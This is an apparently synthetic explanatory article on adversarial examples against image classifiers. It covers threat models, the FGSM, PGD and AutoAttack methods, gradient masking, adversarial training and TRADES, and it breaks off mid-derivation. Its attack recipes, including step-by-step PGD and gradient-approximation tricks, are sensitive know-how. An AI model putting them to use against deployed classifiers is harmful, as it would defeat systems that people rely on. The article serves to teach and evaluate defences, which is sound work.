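# Adversarial training, TRADES, MART and k-winners-take-all: how four defences against adversarial examples work and compare

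## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, but an attacker can take a picture they classify correctly and, with changes too small for a person to see, make them misclassify it, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these altered pictures adversarial examples. By the early 2020s, there were more than 3,000 papers on them, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

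Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples. TRADES and MART also do this, but they change the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. K-winners-take-all changes the network itself and aims to deny attackers useful information. A defence can look strong simply because it was tested with a weak attack, so comparing the four requires careful measurement.

### From picture to loss

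To a computer, a colour image x is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A classifier with K classes turns x into K scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

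CE = −log p_y

A network's loss is about 0.11 when it gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives it 0.1. Training lowers the average loss by following its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. An attacker can compute the same kind of gradient with respect to the pixels and use it to raise the loss.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p:

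KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions, p and q, is zero when they are identical. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), it is about 0.23. Unlike cross-entropy, it needs no correct label, so it can compare a network's output on a clean image with its output on an altered copy. TRADES and MART both use it that way.

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Early work also used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Most of the networks are residual networks, in which shortcuts add a layer's input to its output. ResNet-18 is a small one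 with 18 layers. A WideResNet (WRN) has more channels in each layer. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times the standard width.

### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it states what the classifier is robust against. This statement is called the threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Capability is normally a limit, ε, on the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. An adversarial example is then an x′ that the network misclassifies, that lies within ε of x, and that is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

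Most papers measure the change to an image with one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker shift every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. Some papers write 0.031, which is almost the same. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences that Croce and colleagues run, uses ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The two limits allow quite different changes. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far above the ℓ2 limit, while an attacker under the ℓ2 limit may change a handful of pixels by much more than 8/255.

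The limits are small so that the true class stays the same. A large enough limit makes the test meaningless. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a solid grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess. They concede that real attackers have no reason to respect such limits, but argue that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. They therefore consider passing the test necessary for robustness, but not sufficient.

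### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why models are vulnerable to adversarial examples. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose three inputs have weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. To raise the score, the attacker adds 0.1 to the inputs with positive weights and subtracts 0.1 from the input with a negative weight. The score rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, the largest possible increase, which equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

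A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose the weights have the same average size as before, about 1.17, and ε is 8/255. The score can then change by 8/255 × 1.17 × 3,072, or about 112. Each value changes less than a third as much as in the small example, but the effect on the score is about 300 times larger. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its pushes up and down mostly cancel. If the weights were all of equal size and a coin toss decided whether each value rose or fell by 8/255, the score would typically change by about 2.

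Experiments support this. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could barely read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large (by standard deviation) reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial changes with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

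It is less clear whether the linear account also explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, since designers build modern networks from nearly linear pieces to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that an image and its adversarial copy lay on different linear pieces, and that the network switched between pieces more often along the attack direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the strict version of the theory. What follows relies only on a weaker version, in which the gradient shows which way to change each of several thousand input values and the small changes add up.

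### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the linear recipe to any network in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction. This is the best possible attack on a linear classifier. On a deep network it is only an approximation, because it uses the gradient at the original image alone, but it often works well. With ε = 0.25, it fooled one MNIST network on 89.4% of images.

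Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and checks the slope again at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's standard attack. For an ℓ∞ limit it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
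4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

As a formula, with Π standing for the correction in step 4:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

For an ℓ2 limit, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, scaled to length 1. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a limit of ε = 8 per pixel value and a step size of α = 2, both on the 0-to-255 scale. Without the correction, seven steps could move a value by 14, which exceeds the limit.

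One of their networks, trained on adversarial examples, shows how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, but 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20).

### Attacks that know less

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient. Black-box attacks need less information. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) classifies them by the information they use, and *Back in Black* (2021) uses nearly the same scheme.

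In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, makes adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target. This works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, even when they are trained on different data, as Szegedy and colleagues found. The attack's strength depends heavily on the substitute. Against the CIFAR-10 network above, examples made with seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for the direct attack. Examples made on a substitute trained only on ordinary images had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

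A score-based attacker can submit images and see the network's probabilities or logits. Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that does not estimate the gradient. Its ℓ∞ version starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image, then repeatedly changes a randomly placed square. It keeps each change only if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink as the search continues.

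Decision-based attacks use the least information, just the network's final label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, rejecting any step that would make the network classify it correctly. These attacks are slow, and according to Carlini and colleagues, it is not unusual for a black-box attack to need more than 100,000 queries.

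Serious tests of a defence nonetheless assume a white-box attacker, because secrets leak. A defence that holds against someone who knows everything about the model will also hold against someone who knows less, but not necessarily the other way round. Black-box attacks are useful in an evaluation as a check on the white-box ones.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size, which someone has to choose, and to the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. For example, if the logits are 10, 8 and 2 and the first class is correct, the network gives the other two classes a combined probability of about 0.12, and the size of the gradient depends on that probability. Multiplying every logit by ten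 leaves the network's decisions unchanged but reduces the probability to about two billionths. The gradient then nearly vanishes, so PGD stalls and the network looks robust.

Their remedy was a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the example the loss is −2/8 = −0.25 before the multiplication and −20/80 = −0.25 after it, so scaling the logits no longer hides anything. Croce and Hein built this loss into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

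- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point so far. This removes the risk of a badly chosen step.
- **APGD-T** uses the same procedure with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aiming in turn at nine wrong classes. It copes with networks whose cross-entropy gradients have faded.
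- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, where the PGD variants look for the highest loss within ε. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the original version.
- **Square Attack**, with 5,000 queries per image, needs no gradient and so can succeed where the other three have nothing to follow.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models and, for all but one, measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The RobustBench leaderboard adopted the set as its standard test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

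### Why a measured figure can only fall

Clean accuracy is easy to measure by running the network on unaltered test images and counting the correct answers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at every point within the limit. Researchers can't try every point, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. They therefore run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The images that the attack breaks are not robust, but a better attack might break some of the others, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

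Suppose a network classifies 8,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 3,000 of those. Measured robust accuracy is 55%. If a second attack, perhaps a weaker one overall, succeeds on 200 of the remaining 5,500, the figure drops to 53%, and those 200 still count as misclassified even if later attacks fail on them. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, proved that adding an attack to a set never lowers the set's success rate. For 29 of 45 leading RobustBench models, their automatically assembled attacks gave robust accuracies lower than the previous best-known figures.

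This holds for one fixed network and one fixed ε. A robust accuracy without a named attack is therefore close to uninformative, since 50% under PGD-20 is a weaker claim than 50% under AutoAttack. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but for most networks that bound is far below the accuracy measured under attack.

### Gradient masking

The worst overestimates of robustness come from gradient masking, where the gradient is useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven depended on it. A defence can mask its gradient by using an operation that has no proper gradient, by adding randomness so that the gradient differs from one run to the next, or by chaining together so many computations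 that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

They list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD. More steps should never hurt, so the iterative attack is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
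- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could swap in a picture of something else.
- Random sampling within ε finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

RobustBench checks for the second sign automatically. It flags a model when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by over 0.2 percentage points further than the gradient-based attacks did. Croce and colleagues added this rule after encountering a k-winners-take-all network.

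A defence can pass all five checks and still mask gradients, because the list does not cover every form of masking. A stronger test is an adaptive attack, which is designed around how the particular defence works. For instance, if one layer blocks the gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that designing such attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein claim only that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defence.

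## 2014 to 2018: training on adversarial examples

The most direct defence is to train the network on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on MNIST in the paper that named the problem. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training images and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2% on unaltered images, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained without the pool. The gain appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the network's inner layers. Their attack solved a slow optimisation problem for every example, which ruled out large experiments.

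FGSM needs only one gradient, so it removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that gives equal weight to each image and its FGSM copy, where θ stands for the network's weights:

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x_FGSM, y)

Goodfellow et al. made new FGSM copies of the training images at every training step, so the attack always targeted the current network. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. A large network's error on unaltered images also fell, from 1.14% to 0.78%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, leaving the error under FGSM at 86% to 90%.

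In their experiments, FGSM examples made on the original, undefended network caused 19.6% error on the defended one, slightly more than the 17.9% from attacking it directly. This looks more worrying in hindsight, because it is one of the warning signs of gradient masking listed earlier.

### Why training on one-step attacks fails

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed the problem at a larger scale in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet using 50 machines, and replaced half of each batch with adversarial examples from a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Against that attack at ε = 16/255, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The gain almost disappeared against an iterative version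 of the attack, which takes more steps. The adversarially trained network scored 1.5% against it and an ordinary one scored 0.7%.

They also found that a network trained and tested with FGSM classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, with 88.7% correct at ε = 8/255 compared with 76.6% on clean images. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to the image, and that change is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect vanished when they switched to an iterative attack or to one-step attacks that do not use the true label.

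Leaked labels may not be the whole explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), by Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, reports the same effect when the attack never uses the true label. It attributes the effect to training on one-step attacks, which distorts the gradient so much that a small step along it can slightly lower the loss.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why this happens. Training on FGSM examples rewards a low loss only at the point FGSM picks. A network can achieve that by being robust everywhere within ε, or by bending its loss sharply around each training image so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. The training loss is low in both cases, and nothing in the procedure favours real robustness.

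They tested this on the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The one-step attack caused 26.6% error. Moving the image a short distance in a random direction before computing the gradient raised the error to 64.8%. Taking two gradient steps instead caused 58.3% error, so for this network a random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the gradient. The network's gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary network, but they pointed in the wrong direction for an attack.

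An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on the randomised attack scored above 90% against that attack but only 18% against PGD-20. They proposed also training on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, because the network being trained cannot weaken those examples. This helped considerably against transfer attacks, but white-box iterative attacks still succeeded.

### The min-max problem

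Mądry and colleagues started from the goal and then asked which attack would serve it. The network should have a low loss at the worst point an attacker can reach:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image, S is the set of changes the threat model allows, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, as an attacker would, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

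The idea of minimising a worst case goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) had already applied it to adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues added a much stronger attack for the inner problem and evidence that the attack solves it well enough.

If the worst-case cross-entropy for an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, then the correct class has a probability above one half at every point within ε of the image, so none of those points is an adversarial example. This guarantee requires the true maximum. A low loss under one particular attack is not enough, as the FGSM-trained networks show.

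For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution, which Goodfellow and colleagues worked out. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The worst allowed change lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

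With the earlier weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the reduction is 0.35. The attacker can therefore flip the predicted class of an image with a margin of 0.3, whose loss rises from 0.55 to 0.72 in the worst case. Training on the worst-case loss shrinks any weight that adds more to the reduction than to the margin. Deep networks have no such formula, so training has to run an attack.

### The training loop

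PGD adversarial training uses PGD for the inner problem. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps, with the ε and step size given earlier:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within ε of the original.
3. Run seven PGD steps on each image, using the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels. The weights stay fixed.
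4. Compute the average cross-entropy loss on the attacked images, with the original labels.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the attacked images as fixed, and update the weights.
6. Discard the attacked images and return to step 1 with the next batch.

Unlike the loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, this one contains no clean images. Each image gets one random start per pass through the data, because it will get a different one on the next pass. The attack takes up most of the computation. Its seven steps and the weight update together require eight rounds of computation through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Later work found variants that need less computation.

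### Is this the right gradient for the weights?

Step 5 treats the attacked image as fixed, but it isn't really. If the weights change, the worst point within ε moves as well. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, explains why training can ignore this. Suppose exactly one change δ* maximises the loss. Then

∇_θ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

At a maximum, moving δ slightly makes no first-order difference to the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights remains.

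The function g(θ, δ) = 2θδ − δ² is a simple example. For a given θ, g is largest at δ = θ, where it equals θ². At θ = 3, the slope of this maximum is 2θ = 6. Holding δ at 3 and differentiating g with respect to θ also gives 2δ = 6. A poor attack that returned δ = 1 would give a slope of 2, and one that returned δ = −1 would give −2, which has the wrong sign. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the same problem arises in networks, where an inner solution far from the best can give a misleading gradient for the weights, and that in practice people stop the inner search early.

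The theorem fits neural networks only approximately. It requires a smooth loss, but common network layers have kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. The theorem also requires the true maximum, but PGD finds only local maxima. They argue that a local maximum is still the worst point in some smaller region, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the training works well against the kind of attack used during training.

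A more serious gap came to light only in 2023, when *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues) gave a counterexample to a corollary stated by Mądry and colleagues. According to the corollary, when several changes to an input are equally harmful, the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Two weights and two equally harmful changes, A and B, are enough to show the problem. Suppose the loss at A rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second, while the loss at B falls by 1 per unit of the first weight and rises by 1 per unit of the second. An attack finds A, and training lowers the weights by 0.3 and 0.1. The loss at A falls by 1.0, but the loss at B rises by 0.2, so the worst-case loss also rises by 0.2. A smaller learning rate shrinks both effects in proportion, so the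 worst-case loss still rises. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses.

Latorre and colleagues built a method that takes this into account. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages. But PGD training still did better on networks with the most common kinds of layer, and they say current theory cannot explain why. The justification for the update in step 5 is therefore mostly empirical. In the original experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training.

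### How well PGD solves the inner problem

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within ε of an image. To test whether PGD gets stuck in poor ones, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended in different places, roughly as far apart as random points would be, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers that were much higher. The loss also levelled off after a few steps.

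From this they conjectured that PGD is about as good as any attack that relies on gradients, and that a network robust to PGD would resist the others too. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely reach them. Every restart also followed the gradient of the same cross-entropy loss, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an attack with a different loss would find, a limitation that AutoAttack later exploited.

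### Network size and the CIFAR-10 results

A robust network must separate boxes of side 2ε around the images, rather than just the images themselves, and this may require a much more complicated boundary. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. Ordinary training worked on the smallest networks, but training against PGD made them predict the same class for every image. Kurakin and colleagues had also found that larger networks gained more from adversarial training.

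"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide on CIFAR-10, training each in three ways. The figures are accuracies on the full test set, with ε = 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
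| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, a sign of label leaking, and they failed completely under PGD. Only PGD training left substantial accuracy under PGD. Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, but its accuracy under PGD-20 by only 2.1 points.

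The wide PGD-trained network became the standard point of comparison, but papers do not always report the same score for it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, lists it at 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% under PGD-20. The original paper gives the same clean accuracy but 45.8% under attack, 1.2 points lower. Both attacks took 20 steps, but the name "PGD-20" does not specify the other settings. The TRADES paper used a step size of 0.003, where the original used 2/255 (about 0.008), and a very slightly smaller ε of 0.031. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the original figure is the tighter one.

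### MNIST, an easier case

The MNIST results were far better. The network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Mądry and colleagues trained it with ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. It correctly classified 98.8% of clean images, 93.2% of images attacked with 40-step PGD, and 89.3% of images under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. A network with ordinary training fell to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM alone.

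However, MNIST is unusual because almost all its pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at least 0.7. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore undoes the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues report that this gives about as much robustness without adversarial training. The adversarially trained network learned to do something similar. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which cut off pixel values below a threshold. When Mądry and colleagues tried building the trained network's methods into other networks by hand, PGD defeated those networks on every test image. There is no such shortcut for colour photographs, so CIFAR-10 is the better guide to what adversarial training can do.

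### The 2018 test of nine defences

In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a number of new defences, several with better reported results than PGD training. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine that were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, as described above. The table gives the accuracy of each defence, used on its own, under the new attacks. The ℓ2 limits are normalised by image size, so they are not comparable with those used elsewhere.

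| Defence | What it does | Test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly drops values inside the network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbours | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
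| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generative model | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds attacks made on an earlier network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |

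Their main tool was the smooth approximation mentioned earlier, which replaces a layer that blocks the gradient. They called the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) because the attacker uses the approximation only in the backward pass, which computes how the network's output depends on the input. The forward pass, which computes the output, still uses the real layer.

Thermometer encoding shows why this is needed. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the string, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, an approximation in which each digit rises gradually with the pixel value. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, and the attack needs more steps, but it reduced accuracy to 0%, from the 50%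 that the defence's designers had measured. Using the approximation in both passes was many times less effective against this defence, because the attack is then computed on a different network.

When a defence is randomised, a gradient from a single run reflects only one random draw, so the attackers averaged gradients over several draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning.

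Thermometer encoding was also combined with adversarial training, with a reported accuracy under attack of 80%. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% of PGD training without the encoding. The training had used a weaker attack made specially for the encoded inputs, so it included no strong adversarial examples. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network also brought no benefit.

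PGD adversarial training survived because it leaves the gradient usable. The trained network consists of ordinary layers, with no encoding for BPDA to replace and no randomness to average out. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for gradient masking in their original evaluation. On CIFAR-10, for example, PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, and direct attacks lowered it more than transferred ones, as expected when gradients are not masked. Athalye and colleagues' attacks succeeded on many images but could not push accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. The claims for cascade adversarial training, by Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, also held, but they were modest. At its smaller perturbation limit of 0.015, the method retained about 15% accuracy, while PGD training retained over 70%.

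### What remained unsatisfactory

By then PGD training was the baseline for new defences, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes it as such. It held this place largely because rival defences had failed, since surviving a set of attacks does not prove that a network is robust. Its best CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the test images under attack, a result Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory".

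The protection was also narrow. Athalye and colleagues point out that training on ℓ∞ examples alone gives only limited robustness under other distances, and the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once ε rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training. Adversarial training was also hard to scale. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training with iterative attacks on ImageNet, without benefit. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* describes the first successful PGD training on ImageNet, which used 53 machines with one graphics processor each.

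Finally, the robust network was less accurate on clean images, at 87.3% against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Researchers went on to argue for years about whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. The more immediate problem was that the min-max loss has only one term, the loss on attacked images, so the trainer can't directly choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. The TRADES paper criticised it for this.

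## January 2019: TRADES, a loss with separate terms for accuracy and stability

In January 2019, Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a way to control that balance. Their loss has a clean term, which rewards accuracy on unaltered images, and a stability term, which rewards giving nearly the same output when an attacker alters the image. A number, β, sets the weight of the stability term. They named the method TRADES, short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization", and derived it from a way of dividing up a classifier's errors.

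### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error is the share of images for which the classifier is wrong somewhere within ε. The unaltered image is itself one of the points within ε, so this can happen in two ways:

- **Natural error:** the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong.
- **Boundary error:** the classifier gets the unaltered image right but some other point within ε wrong. The image then lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes.

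No image can fall into both groups, so the shares add up. Writing R for the error of a classifier f:

R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f)

The wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD-20. Its natural error was therefore 12.7%, and its robust error was at least 54.2%, since a stronger attack could find more failures. The difference between them, the boundary error, was at least 41.5%, so most of the network's failures under attack were on images that it classified correctly when they were unperturbed.

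### A case where the two errors conflict

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that lowering one error can raise the other. Suppose each "image" is a single number x, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Stripes of width ε divide this range, and the true label alternates between −1 and +1 from stripe to stripe. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes.

The Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on unaltered inputs, follows the stripes exactly. But every point is within 0.1 of a neighbouring stripe, so an attacker can always push it across an edge. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, but it has no boundary, so an attacker can't change its answer.

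| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier can have a robust error below 1/2 here. A point x in one stripe and the point x + 0.1 in the next have different labels and are within ε of each other. If the classifier gives x's label everywhere within ε of x, it also gives that label at x + 0.1, where it is wrong. So at most one point in each pair can be robust.

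The example relies on stripes no wider than ε, so an allowed change can alter the true class. Researchers choose ε for photographs to avoid this, and they disagree about whether there is a similar trade-off between accuracy and stability for real images.

### Replacing errors with losses

Training can't minimise these errors directly. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves every prediction unchanged, so the error has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is also NP-hard in general, even without an attacker. Training therefore minimises a smoother substitute for the error, called a surrogate loss.

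With two classes, the classifier outputs one score f(x) and predicts +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. If y is the true label, the product f(x)y is positive when the prediction is right. A surrogate function φ turns this product into a loss. The hinge loss, for example, is φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), which falls to zero once the product reaches 1.

A surrogate is useful only if lowering it leads to the right decisions. Zhang and colleagues require it to be classification-calibrated: whenever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind have the label +1 with probability η = 0.8. The expected hinge loss at score α is

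0.8 · max(1 − α, 0) + 0.2 · max(1 + α, 0)

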